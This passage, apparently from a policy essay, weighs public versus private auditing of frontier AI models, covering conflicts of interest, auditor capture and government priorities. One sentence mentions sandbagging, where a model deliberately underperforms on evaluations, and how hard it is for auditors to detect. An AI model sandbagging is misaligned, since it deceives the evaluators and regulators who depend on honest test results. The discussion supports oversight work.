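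| Politicians can change the examiner's priorities | Less directly | Yes | Yes |

A public certifier with legal powers would not have the conflict of interest that ruined Andersen's audits, because it would not lose income when it gave a company a bad report. It could also inspect companies that would never invite a private auditor. Governments may hold classified information about weapons, which lets their staff ask questions that most private evaluators could not.

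A public authority would still have to rely on the same imperfect tests as a private auditor. A result of 3,000 clean trials would be no more informative if a public authority certified it. Government employees would also be no better at detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, than private auditors with the same skills and access.

Long stays inside a company can also make examiners less critical, whoever pays them. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, go to Friday drinks and become friends with the people they are checking. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating auditors between companies would help, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works, and companies worry that rotating auditors would carry secrets from one developer to another.

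Governments also have interests of their own. Hatheway notes that the United States' stated policy is to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". An official who thinks a model is unsafe may have to explain to a minister or president why a foreign competitor should be allowed to get ahead. A new government could change the priorities of a body such as CAISI. A private auditor with customers in several countries might be freer to criticise a model that the home government wants to promote.

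It therefore makes sense for one body to order an audit and another to carry it out. A public authority could require the audit, choose the team and receive the full report, while private specialists examined the model. The Commission can already do something close to this by appointing independent experts. Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to match private salaries.

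Under this arrangement, an authority rather than the company chooses the experts, and it can draw on METR, Apollo or Faculty without employing them all. But the experts may still not be independent. If the Commission appointed a team that had recently worked for the developer, or for the consulting business that sells the developer's products, the same conflicts of interest would arise. To avoid them, the Commission would need to know about those ties before the appointment and have another qualified team available.
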